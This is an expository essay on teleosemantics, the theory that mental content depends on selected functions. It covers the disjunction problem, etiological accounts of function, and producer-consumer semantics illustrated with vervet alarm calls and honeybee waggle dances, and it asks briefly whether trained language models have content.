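# Teleosemantics: whether meaningful content requires a biological history

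## What a theory of content has to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how thoughts, perceptions and signs come to be about things. Its central claim is that a state is about something because of what the state is for, and that it has this purpose because of its history, usually a history of natural selection. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a version in 1984, and Fred Dretske published his in 1986. The theories are influential but controversial, largely because they imply that an organism's past affects the content of its present thoughts, a consequence that Godfrey-Smith (1998) points out in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*.

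### Content, and two questions about it

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) uses the example of the belief that Elvis Presley once visited Paris. The belief is true if Elvis did go to Paris and false if he did not. This is determined by the belief's content, which is what the belief is about, and so how things have to be for it to be true. A belief that Elvis visited London has a different content, so the same facts about his travels could make one belief true and the other false. Other mental states have content too, but we call perceptions accurate or illusory, and desires satisfied or unsatisfied. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are.

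The belief is presumably some arrangement of neurons in a skull, and it is hard to see how neurons could represent a fact about a dead singer and a distant city. Aboutness, which philosophers call "intentionality" (the word has nothing special to do with intending), also differs from the ordinary relations between physical things. You can sit next to someone only if that person exists. But as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality*, people had beliefs about phlogiston, which does not exist, and a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there are none. So it will not be enough to find some physical link between the neurons and the thing they are about, because that thing may not exist or may not be as the belief represents it.

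A theory of content has to answer two questions, and it is easy to answer one and mistake that for answering both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls them the representational status question and the content-determination question. The first is what makes a brain state a representation, when most states of most things represent nothing. The second is what gives it this content and no other. Similarly, an archaeologist who finds a clay tablet covered in scratches might ask whether the scratches are writing and, if so, what they mean.

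Most of the debate has been about the second question, which content a state has. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes this a criticism of teleosemantics in particular. The theory is not obviously circular, because natural selection involves no representation. But it starts from a system that already puts its inner states to organized use, and it explains what those states mean without explaining how the system came to be organized that way. This seems a fair objection to anyone who offers teleosemantics as an account of how representation began. It does less damage to the theory's answer to the second question. Still, the first question has to be answered for an unfamiliar kind of system, where it is unclear whether anything inside counts as a representation.

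### Original and derived content

Some things have content only because people give it to them. By convention, the sign "%" means percent and a red octagon by the road means stop. A printed sentence about Napoleon is about him because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him. This is derived content, which depends on an interpreter or a designer.

Papineau gives the usual reason for thinking that not all content can be like this. If the sentence gets its meaning from the thoughts of those who understand it, those thoughts must get their content from somewhere too. If further thoughts interpret them, the same question arises about those thoughts, and so on without end. So it seems that some states must have original content, which no interpreter or designer gives them. One old idea is that consciousness supplies it, since an experience of seeing a tree seems to present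 a tree just by how it feels. Papineau rejects this because he thinks a state with exactly the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing. He argues for that elsewhere, and many philosophers still disagree.

Dennett and Haugeland give an example that illustrates the distinction and also challenges it somewhat. An American soft-drink machine enters an internal state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. A worthless metal slug sometimes puts it into Q as well, and we say that the machine made a mistake. Nothing in the mechanism marks the slug as the wrong cause. The machine detects quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs, only because of what its designers and owners want from it. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was made from the same metal stock as the American coin. The hardware is unchanged, but Q now counts as correct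 when a quarter-balboa causes it and as an error when a US quarter does.

Dennett and Haugeland doubt that mental representations are original in any sense that sets them apart from artifacts. They call the idea that artifacts have only derived content, while we have the real thing, a persuasive theme rather than an argument. Teleosemantics overlaps with both views. Teleosemanticists agree that a state's purpose determines which of its uses are correct and which are mistakes, as with the vending machine, but they deny that the purpose always has to be somebody's. If natural selection can make an inner state *for* something without anyone intending it, the resulting content is original in the sense defined above.

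### What it takes to naturalize content

To naturalize content is to explain what makes a state have its content without using meaning, aboutness or any similar notion. In 1984, Jerry Fodor stated the minimum requirement as a formula, "R represents S if C", where C contains no words for meaning or mental states. Paul Grice's account of what speakers mean does not meet this requirement. Grice held, roughly, that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in hearers by getting them to recognize that very intention. That may be right about speech, but an intention has content of its own, which the account does not explain.

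Passing Fodor's test is not enough either, because a theory of content should explain what representing *is* as well as identify cases of it. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins compares the theory with explaining temperature by a substance called caloric. Suppose someone asks what caloric is, and the answer is that it is whatever increases in a pan of water by the mechanism at work when you put the pan on a lit stove. This answer identifies caloric without using any forbidden words, but it explains nothing.

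Some things in nature seem to have meaning. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, this kind of meaning cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles, she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it, so it can be false, and so can thoughts. A naturalistic theory therefore has to explain how meaning that can be false arises from the kind that cannot.

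### The cat and the small fox

Causation is the obvious place to start. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper set off the modern discussion, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy rather than of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it. Resemblance can't explain the difference, since the twins look the same. Perhaps thoughts work similarly, and a thought is about cats because cats cause it.

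According to the crude causal theory, a type of mental state means that there is a cat just when every state of that type is caused by a cat, and the same goes for dogs and everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat is usually caused by cats. One day a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan is mistaken, because she believes there is a cat and there isn't one. But the crude theory doesn't allow this. Since a fox has now caused the belief, beliefs of this type are not always caused by cats. They are always caused by something that is either a cat or a small fox, so the theory implies that the belief means there is a cat or a small fox. Joan's belief is then true, because there is a small fox in front of her.

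For any example of error, not just the fox, the theory includes the cause of the error in the belief's content, so the belief no longer counts as mistaken. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. To solve it, we need a reason to say that the belief means *cat* and not *cat or small fox*. Joan's case presents the same problem as the vending machine's, except that she has no owners whose intentions could settle it.

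Counting only reliable causes would exclude flukes like the fox, but not regular mistakes. Cummins imagines someone who systematically takes shrews for mice. Shrews reliably cause that person's "mouse" symbol, so the theory still wrongly implies that the symbol applies to shrews.

Another repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This excludes some foxes, but it does not explain why the state means *cat* rather than *cat in good light*, or why it should still mean *cat* after dark. It also fails to exclude the intermediate causes between the animal and the belief. Even in the best light, a cat causes the belief by way of an image on Joan's retina, and nobody thinks her belief is about her retina. If we define normal conditions as those in which Joan gets it right, we assume the notion of error that we set out to explain.

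Fodor's own remedy is known as asymmetric dependence. Shrews cause the "mouse" symbol only because they look like mice, so the link from shrews to the symbol depends on the link from mice to the symbol. The reverse does not hold, because if I learned to tell the two animals apart, mice would still cause the symbol and shrews would not. On this view, the symbol's content is determined by the link on which the others depend. Cummins objects that the asymmetry comes from how one imagines breaking the links. Each link has two steps, from the animal to the mousy look and from the look to the symbol. If the second step breaks, both animals lose their link to the symbol. If the first step breaks for either animal, the other's link survives. The dependence is one-way only if we treat the two animals differently. Cummins admits to having no knock-down reply to someone who simply stipulates the different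 treatment, but doubts that the result still explains anything.

No solution is generally accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, the recurring fault is that accounts tend to presuppose the meaning they are supposed to explain.

### Why functions look like a remedy

Cummins tells a story against Fodor that also hints at another approach. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion and trains its children to catch mice, but mice have become so rare that the children practice on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognize one. Only shrews have ever caused the symbol she acquired in training, yet Cummins holds that it means *mouse*, since the purpose of the training was to catch a mouse. The example isn't decisive, because Broomhilda also knows that shrews don't work in the potion, and that knowledge may partly explain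 why her symbol means *mouse*. But it does separate what a symbol is for from what causes it.

Functions provide the separation that the crude causal theory lacked, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why we call it damaged. Dretske applied this point to indication. A state cannot indicate a cat when there is no cat, just as smoke cannot mean fire where nothing burns, but it can have the *function* of indicating cats and fail to perform it. If that is the function of Joan's state, then the state fails to perform its function when a fox causes it, and its content is still *cat*.

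The explanation now depends on where the function comes from. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because engineers wanted it to, but wanting already has content, so functions of that sort can't explain original content. Teleosemantics appeals instead to proper functions, what an item is supposed to do whether or not it can, and usually explains these by the past effects for which selection favored items of that kind. Whether such functions are precise enough to fix the content as *cat* rather than one of its rivals is a separate question, and a harder one than the example of Joan suggests.

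The word "function" can lead readers to confuse teleosemantics with functionalism, a much better-known doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the causal role it plays in the system it belongs to. In a simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the wish to be out of it and, unless something stronger prevents it, wincing. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whatever its history, including an android made of silicon. Functions of this kind are causal-role functions. A part's causal-role function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole, so a part that can no longer do something no longer has the causal-role function of doing it.

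Teleosemantics bases content on what a part of a system is *supposed* to do, so it allows that two systems could match in every present detail and still differ in what their states are about. Many philosophers with no interest in selection also think physical duplicates can differ in content if they live in different surroundings. Teleosemantics and functionalism are not always distinct, since some functionalists appeal to a state's *normal* causal role to allow for illness and damage. They then have to explain what "normal" means, and one option is to define it by a history of selection.

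Papineau discusses a rival to teleosemantics called success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927. It identifies a belief's truth condition with the circumstances in which acting on the belief would satisfy the believer's desires. This also gives a standard that a belief can fail to meet, but without referring to the past. So the disjunction problem shows that content needs some standard of success and failure that does not shift with every new cause, but it does not by itself prove that this standard must come from history.

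### A system with a different kind of past

Language models make the proposal harder to assess. A language model is a neural network, a program built of simple connected units, in which numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a base model that can continue almost any text. Post-training adjusts the weights further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods: developers train the model on selected examples, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding.

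Joan's problem arises in almost the same form for AI models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what would make a state inside a model represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue, for Fodor's reasons, that correlations between inner states and inputs cannot settle this. They ask whether content requires the right historical origin or can also arise from learning and design. A trained model has a history in which success and failure shaped what it is now, but it is not alive and has no ancestors that survived by getting things right. We therefore need to find out whether content needs a history at all and, if it does, whether that history must be biological.

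## Functions as effects that were selected

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only pumping is its function, although every working heart does both and the noise is sometimes useful, for instance in diagnosis. A theory of function has to explain this difference. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, says it should also account for how mentioning a trait's function can explain why the trait exists, and how a trait can have a function that it is unable to perform.

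The etiological theory tries to do all this with the idea that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led selection to favor them. (An etiology is an account of causes or origins.) The idea is much older than teleosemantics. According to *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2020), the French philosopher Edmond Goblot defended a version of it at the start of the twentieth century. But the modern debate began with Larry Wright.

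### Wright, Millikan and Neander

In 1973 Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump, and the pumping results from their being there. So Wright's formula correctly identifies pumping as their function, provided that we understand the word "because".

The difficulty is that a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't have brought it into existence. Perhaps it is there because *earlier* hearts pumped, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright rejected this reading and never explained how what hearts do now could cause them to be there now. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, had already complained that Wright's "because" needs analysis as much as "function" does.

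Millikan adopts the reading that Wright rejected, and bases her definition on copying. The heart in your chest descends, by way of genes, from a long line of earlier hearts, and a word you say today copies earlier uses of the same word. Millikan calls a group of items related in this way a reproductively established family. Roughly, a member of such a family has F as a direct proper function if earlier members did F, partly thanks to the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F. (Other items have derived proper functions, which they get from whatever produced them.)

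Millikan notes in a later essay, *Biofunctions*, that this rough version is too broad because it also fits the stages of any cycle. Rain fills the lakes, the lakes evaporate and more rain falls, so today's rain exists partly because of what earlier rain did, but it has no purpose. Millikan therefore adds that the family must have survived because of a correlation between its distinctive traits and their effects. Rain doesn't meet this condition, because a correlation requires a contrast with cases that lacked the trait and did worse, and rain has never had competitors.

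The correlation must also be due to what the trait causes, and this requirement excludes thumping. Hearts that pump also thump, so selection preserved animals with thumping hearts, but it was the pumping that kept them alive. In Elliott Sober's terms, which Millikan adopts, thumping hearts were selected, but they were selected *for* pumping. They were also selected for moving oxygen around the body and for keeping the animal alive, because each of these effects helps to bring about the next. Millikan doubts that any biological device has just one function. Having several functions is not a problem in the case of hearts, but it may be one when we want a function to determine a single content.

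Karen Neander's definition, published in 1991 in *Functions as Selected Effects*, is narrower than Millikan's. The function of a part is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors, or relatives who shared their genes, to reproduce, and thereby caused natural selection to favor the genes for that part. This covers hearts and eyes, while Millikan intends hers to cover words, customs, tools and learned behavior as well.

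Millikan and Neander also disagree about the purpose of such a definition. Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection, so "function" can't mean an effect that selection favored. Millikan replies that her definition, like "water is H2O", describes what functional things have in common, whether or not the people who talk about them know it. She isn't analyzing what anyone means by the word, so she doesn't think imaginary counterexamples can refute her definition. Neander thinks it is a mistake to give up on analyzing concepts, but she analyzes modern biologists' concept of function, so Harvey's ignorance of selection doesn't count against her definition either.

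Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, quotes a version of Neander's definition that requires the genes to have become more common, and argues that this is too strong. Suppose a population consists of "Doves", animals that retreat from any serious attack, and a mutation introduces "Hawks", which fight. Hawks do very well at first because Doves give way to them, but as Hawks spread, they meet and injure each other more often. On certain assumptions about the harm done by fighting, the population settles into a stable mixture. Doves are now rarer than before, but some remain because they avoid injury. Avoiding injury is therefore a function of their behavior, even though the behavior was becoming less common when it acquired that function. A trait can have a function as long as selection explains why it is still present, however common it is.

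### Why the trait is there

In 2014, Tim Caro and colleagues argued that a function of zebras' stripes is to deter biting flies. As Garson points out, this was also meant to explain why zebras have stripes rather than being one color. Stripes must exist before they can have effects, so the etiological theory explains today's stripes by an effect of *earlier* stripes. Those stripes kept flies off some of the ancestors of today's zebras, which therefore left more descendants, and the descendants inherited the stripes.

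Cummins denies that functions can explain why natural traits are present. One of his examples is the contractile vacuole, which freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms) use to get rid of excess water. He argues that a protozoan has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and that they would do so whatever the vacuole did. Mutation changes the genetic plan, and selection can only eliminate organisms with bad plans.

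Millikan answers that nothing has a single cause. If vacuoles kept some of a protozoan's ancestors alive, then without them the protozoan and its own vacuole might not exist. I think this is right, and Cummins comes close to granting it, since he accepts that selection may explain why there are protozoans of that sort. The etiological theory requires only that selection be part of the reason organisms with a given genetic plan still exist, not that selection produced the plan.

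### The heart that cannot pump

A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. According to Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, a trait's history determines its function, while its present structure determines whether it can perform that function. The diseased heart comes from the same line of pumping hearts as a healthy one.

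A trait can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan suggests that the typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. Attracting mates is still its function, because the displays that succeeded are why animals continue to display.

Causal-role functions, which Cummins defends, don't easily allow for this. In one of his examples, a worker's function on an assembly line is whatever the worker contributes to the line's capacity to make the product. This describes well how engineers and physiologists explain complicated things. But the function depends on which capacity we want to explain. Griffiths observes that the human body has a capacity to die of an infestation of liver flukes, and relative to that capacity, the liver's function is to accommodate flukes.

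Cummins partially replies that talk of functions is worthwhile only when simple capacities combine in a complex way to produce a capacity of a quite different kind. The heart's thumping contributes to the noise of the circulatory system, but explaining a noise by smaller noises is trivial. He accepts that this is a matter of degree. This requirement may not exclude the flukes, since dying of a parasite is presumably a complicated process.

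The diseased heart is a worse problem. Cummins says explicitly that a thing has the function of pumping only if it can pump, so a heart too diseased to pump doesn't have that function and can't be failing to perform it.

If a heart's function is what hearts do *normally*, Millikan argues, then what counts as normal depends on history. Her example is a mouse called Amos, who is disposed to run away from cats, but not underwater or at 1000 degrees Fahrenheit, so we have to specify normal conditions. These can't be the conditions that mice are usually in, because then, if every other mouse were thrown into outer space, Amos's main normal disposition would be to explode. They can't be the best conditions for a mouse either, because those include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which these dispositions actually helped mice to survive,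 which is a fact about history. We also can't define a heart's function as what most hearts do, because a disease might affect every member of a species. Griffiths credits this point to Neander, and mentions viral infections that do this to some plants.

Some philosophers accept the consequence and deny that biology needs a notion of malfunction. Others try to base a standard of failure on an organism's goals or its present organization. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that even when physiologists are only explaining how a body works, they rely on a notion of normal functioning that Cummins's original definition does not provide.

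Still, the two kinds of function are compatible. Millikan regards both as legitimate, and Griffiths defines a trait's proper functions as the causal-role functions it had in contributing to ancestors' capacity to survive and reproduce. But only proper functions allow for failure, so teleosemantics has to rely on those.

### Flippers, vestiges and traits that never vary

Millikan's and Neander's definitions, as stated above, set no limit on how long ago the selection must have happened. Penguins' flippers and the emu's tiny wings both descend from forelimbs that selection favored for flying. If selection at any time in the past is enough, these limbs still have the function of flight, and all of them are malfunctioning. The problem may be widespread, because many traits seem to have started out doing something else. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones may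 have begun as a store of phosphates.

Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith responded with "modern history" theories, on which only recent selection counts. This includes selection that maintains a trait every member of a species already has, by weeding out harmful mutations. In Griffiths's version, F is a proper function of a trait if we have to mention F's contribution to fitness to explain, by recent selection, why some organisms still have the trait. "Recent" means within a period long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect a useless trait to have degenerated significantly. A trait that has not contributed to fitness by doing F for that long is a vestige relative to F, though it may still have other functions. For example, Darwin thought that our ancestors bared their teeth in preparation for attack, whereas in humans the expression only shows anger.

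The theory also distinguishes between two eyes that can't see, even if they are equally useless, because their histories differ. If an injury blinds someone, the eye is failing to perform its function, because the person's recent ancestors benefited from sight. A naked mole rat's eye is not malfunctioning, because eyes have not provided sight in that lineage for a long time.

Cummins would not accept all of this. He imagines that flying stops helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no predators. He thinks we would still say their wings have the function of enabling flight. On a modern history theory, the wings would eventually lose that function.

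Schwartz (1999) raises a more serious objection in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Selection occurs only when a trait varies and the variation is heritable and affects fitness. If hearts have not varied in the relevant way recently, there has been no recent selection for pumping, and on a modern history theory pumping is not their function. The problem may be worst for the most important traits, because selection tends to favor genetic arrangements that protect them from disruption and so limit their variation. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stephen Stearns and Tadeusz Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits most important to fitness varied least.

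Even when there is variation, selection may favor a trait for an effect other than its supposed function. Suppose some birds are born with feathers that are worse both for flying and for keeping warm. If these birds die of cold before they ever try to fly, recent selection has favored good feathers for warmth and not for flight. Something similar may be true of a mouse gene called *Syk*. When biologists studying its role in the immune system disabled it, most of the mice died before birth or just after, apparently because the gene is also involved in blood vessel development.

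Griffiths anticipates part of this, since he also counts selection that *would* have occurred if mutations had not been unusually scarce. That covers cases where mutations happen not to arise, but not the birds that die of cold. Godfrey-Smith accepts the risk that, if traits mostly persist through inertia, many of the functions we attribute to them are not really functions. Schwartz thinks biologists can't mean recent selection when they talk about functions, because they seldom have evidence about it yet are confident about what hearts are for.

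His own proposal, which he calls the continuing usefulness account, has two conditions. Selection must have favored the trait for doing F at some time, however long ago, and doing F must recently have made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. Flippers therefore lose the function of flight, as they should. Hearts keep the function of pumping even if they have stopped varying, because the second condition does not require competition.

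I think this is the best of the three versions, though Schwartz leaves "recently" undefined. It also gives selection a smaller role than before, because a trait now keeps its function by being useful. Schwartz still requires selection, rather than just a record of usefulness, because a function is supposed to explain why the trait is common or has the form it does, and recent usefulness alone wouldn't explain that. The case for requiring selection therefore depends heavily on the claim that functions are explanatory, and less on malfunction, which a record of past usefulness might also allow for.

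### Norms without an "ought"

In this theory, words like "proper", "supposed to" and "malfunction" do not express values, though they may seem to. Millikan says she chose "proper" for its connection with the Latin *proprius*, meaning one's own. Functions are norms only in the sense that they set a standard from which things can depart. An average is a norm in this sense, and so is the regularity behind the remark that, with a sky like that, it ought to be sunny tomorrow. A proper function is neither of these, but it implies no more approval than they do.

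Some functions are not good for the organism. Griffiths describes genes that interfere with cell division and so get into more than their share of the sex cells. One such gene persists in house mice, although inheriting it from both parents is disastrous for the mouse. Selection favored the gene for getting into extra sex cells, so that is its function, but nobody would say that the gene ought to do it. Cummins mentions that certain salmon die because their sex organs function.

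According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, proponents can all agree that no "ought" follows from a statement about functions without another premise. If the function of a heart is to pump and this heart can't, the heart is malfunctioning. To conclude that anyone ought to treat it, we need a further premise, such as that the patient's life is worth saving. David Hume warned against deriving what ought to be from what is, and the etiological theory doesn't require that derivation.

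The same is true of content. If teleosemantics is right, history helps to determine what Joan's belief is about, and so whether it is false when she is looking at a fox. Whether she *ought* to have believed something else is a separate question. Some philosophers reserve the word "normative" for claims that entail an "ought", and in that sense neither functions nor contents are normative on this theory. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that meaning something by a word involves obligations about how to use it. But a descriptive standard is enough to explain how a belief can be false, which is all that the problem of the cat and the small fox required.

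## How a function is supposed to yield a content

A heart has a function but isn't about anything, so a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning but not mistaken. Teleosemantics therefore needs a rule for getting from functions to contents, that is, for determining what a state is about from the history of the state and of the systems that make and use it. Dretske, Millikan, Papineau, Neander and Nicholas Shea have each proposed one. They disagree mainly about whether content depends on what causes a state or on what the state helps the organism do.

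### The function of indicating

Suppose someone puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image, and reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would say the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But as Baker, Lange and colleagues point out in *Use and usability* (2026), the person's visual states carry just as much information about the object's position as before. A state that used to occur when an object was on the left now occurs when one is on the right, and the new correlation is as reliable as the old one, so information alone gives us no reason to call either one wrong.

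Dretske's rule is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This gives a reason to think that someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right misperceives where objects are. The person's visual states acquired their functions before the glasses went on. If selection or learning favored a state for indicating objects on the left, the state still wrongly represents an object on the left when an object on the right causes it.

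According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, Dretske holds that a state of type R indicates C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, as long as certain background "channel conditions" hold. For instance, a fuel gauge that reads empty indicates an empty tank, provided that its wiring is intact. An earlier version of the definition also mentioned background knowledge, but Dretske had to remove this before using the definition to explain content, because knowledge itself has content. In response to a puzzle about magnetic bacteria, he also required that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing.

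This theory is demanding because a state can't be selected for indicating something it never indicated. There must have been a time when the state guaranteed that the thing it indicates was present. A signal that was often wrong from the start doesn't meet this condition, however useful it was.

### Callers and listeners

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys might be signals of that kind. Vervets have one call for leopards and other carnivorous mammals, one for eagles and one for snakes. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* describes experiments from 1980 in which Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recordings of the calls. Monkeys that heard the leopard call ran up into trees. The eagle call made them look up and move into cover, and the snake call made them look down and search the vegetation, often standing on their hind legs.

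Papineau imagines vervets that give the eagle call so readily that clouds and airplanes cause most of the calls, though he doesn't claim that real vervets do this. Natural selection could easily produce such a system, because a needless glance upward does a vervet much less harm than missing an eagle, which may kill it. But then the call never indicated eagles in Dretske's sense, unless the channel conditions exclude clouds and airplanes. We would need a reason for excluding them that doesn't already assume that the call is about eagles.

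Papineau looks to the listeners to determine what a call means. He uses Millikan's distinction between a representation's producer, which makes it, and its consumer, which uses it. Here the producer is the vervet monkey that calls and the consumer is the monkey that hears the call. Looking up and taking cover at the eagle call helped listeners only when there was an eagle, so the call means that there is an eagle, even if clouds cause most of the calls. Running into a tree helps against a leopard but makes a monkey more vulnerable to eagles, so the leopard call has a different content. Young vervets often give the eagle call for birds that aren't raptors, which on this account is a mistake.

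The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, mentions signals in the primate visual system that guide the arm and hand. The consumer is the system that moves the hand, and its function is to grasp nearby objects. The signals therefore represent where those objects are.

Papineau argues that a consumer interprets a signal by acting, not by having a further thought. A monkey that looks up is treating the call as a sign of an eagle, whether or not it also thinks about eagles. So the response can give the call a content without having one itself. This is his reply to the objection that the account explains a sign's meaning by how somebody understands it, which would restart the regress that original content was meant to stop.

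### Reading a waggle dance

Millikan's theory also applies to signals with more structure, such as the honeybee's waggle dance. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. She walks in a straight line while shaking her abdomen (the waggle run), then circles back to her starting point and repeats the run. Other bees follow the dance and fly out to look for the food.

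To work out what a bee's dance means, we first identify its producer, the dancer, and its consumers, the bees that follow her. We then ask what the followers' response is for. Responding to dances helped past colonies survive because it brought in food, so the function of the response is to get food.

We next consider only the past occasions on which the response succeeded, and so helped to preserve this way of responding, and we explain how it succeeded. Millikan calls this a Normal explanation, where the capital letter marks the historical sense of the word, as in the case of Amos the mouse. On those occasions, a bee that had followed a dance flew a certain distance in a certain direction and found food because there was food there. This explanation requires a systematic correspondence between dances and the locations of food. The correspondence gives us what Millikan calls a mapping rule,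 which assigns a place to each possible dance. The content of a dance is that there is food at the place the rule assigns to it.

Biologists have measured this correspondence. The angle between the waggle run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the direction of the sun. For food that lies 90 degrees clockwise from the sun, the bee runs 90 degrees clockwise from straight up. The duration of the run depends on the distance. Kohl and Rutschmann (2021), in *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions*, trained bees to visit feeders at nine distances along a forest road and filmed their dances. The average run lasted 0.41 seconds when the feeder was 100 meters away and 2.20 seconds when it was 1.7 kilometers away. Up to about one kilometer, the following formula fits the results well:

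duration in seconds = 0.2917 + 1.4282 × distance in kilometers

To get from the duration to the distance, we subtract 0.2917 and divide by 1.4282. A run of one second therefore means that the food is about 500 meters away. If the sun is due south, the rule gives these contents:

| Waggle run | Direction of the food | Distance of the food |
|---|---|---|
| Straight up for 0.6 seconds | South | About 220 meters |
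| 45° counterclockwise from vertical for 1.0 second | Southeast | About 500 meters |
| 90° clockwise from vertical for 1.7 seconds | West | About 990 meters |

The rule also covers dances that no bee has ever performed, because changes in the dance correspond to changes in the place. If the run turns by ten degrees, the direction of the food does too, and if the run lasts a seventh of a second longer, the food is about 100 meters farther away. *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances* notes that bees also circle back more quickly when the food is more valuable. Millikan holds that every representation belongs to a system with some structure of this kind. For an alarm call, the structure may involve only time and place, so that a call here and now means there is a predator here and now.

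Suppose a bee performs the dance in the second row of the table, but the food is 500 meters to the west. Her dance is false, whatever caused it, because the food isn't where it would have to be for the followers to succeed as their ancestors did. If the followers come across other flowers on the way southeast, they get food, but not in the Normal way, and the dance is still false.

The formula makes the contents look more precise than they are. *Do honey bee (Apis mellifera) foragers recruit their nestmates to native forbs* uses a different calibration, on which a one-second run means about 600 meters. In the *Proceedings of the 2019 American Bee Research Conference*, Roger Schürch compares two calibrations and reports that individual bees vary so much that the difference between the calibrations has no biological importance. The formula also describes how dancers behave on average, while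 Millikan's rule depends on what the followers needed. They presumably needed the food to be close enough to find after flying roughly the right distance, so the content is probably something like "food about 500 meters to the southeast".

Unlike Dretske, Millikan requires a consumer, a system that natural selection or learning has shaped to respond to the state in cooperation with its producer. Without a consumer, the state represents nothing, however reliably it indicates something. But Millikan doesn't require the state ever to have guaranteed the condition it represents. Honeybee dances, for example, only had to be right often enough for following them to be worthwhile.

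### Oxygen, gravity and hungry leopards

For the bees following a dance to succeed, the food had to be in the right place, but there also had to be oxygen and roughly the usual gravity. If a dance represents everything their success required, it seems that it should also mean that there is enough oxygen in the air, but nobody thinks it does.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits to Shea and to Bergman, is that the content includes only conditions specific to the representation, meaning those that are not required, and do not Normally obtain, when the representation is absent. Oxygen is present whether or not any bee is dancing, so it isn't part of the content. Withrington finds another reply in Millikan's 1984 book, that only the least detailed Normal explanation determines the content. A fuller explanation would mention oxygen, but only as background. The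 mapping rule also supports leaving oxygen out, since turning a dance by 45 degrees changes where the food has to be but doesn't affect the oxygen. So the objection about oxygen and gravity doesn't seem serious for Millikan's theory.

Conditions that come and go are harder to deal with. Withrington points out that a leopard that has just eaten is no danger to monkeys unless it has cubs to feed. Running into a tree therefore helped only when the leopard was hungry or had cubs, and Millikan's procedure seems to imply that this condition is part of what the call means. Shea and Bergman's reply doesn't exclude the condition, because hungry leopards are not usually nearby when no monkey is calling. But vervets can't tell a hungry leopard from a full one, and the biologists who study the calls take them to be about leopards, hungry or not.

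Millikan has replied to a similar objection about hoverflies by arguing that a producer can have the function of signaling such a specific condition only if it is sensitive to signs of that condition, and hoverflies have no such signs available. Withrington answers that Millikan's notion of sensitivity requires only a correlation, and the leopard call did correlate with hungry leopards on the occasions that mattered for selection. If so, Millikan needs a stronger connection than correlation between the producer and what it signals. Her later work gives producers a larger role, and she denies that she ever meant the consumer alone to determine content.

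### Starting from desires

Papineau first developed his theory for creatures with beliefs and desires, and it starts with the desires. A desire's content is the effect that past selection favored the desire for producing. The selection may have been natural selection among the creature's ancestors, or learning in which the effect served as a reward. Most desires have a series of useful effects, so Papineau counts only the most immediate one that the desire itself is supposed to produce. A desire for water is supposed to get water into the body, and it has fulfilled that function even if the stomach then malfunctions and the water does no good.

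Papineau adapts success semantics to beliefs, so a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires behind the action. Suppose a belief leads a hungry person to search the fridge. The search will satisfy the person's desire if there is food in the fridge, so the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge. But the search also depends on other beliefs, such as one about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs, then compares different sets that share a belief to work out what that belief contributes.

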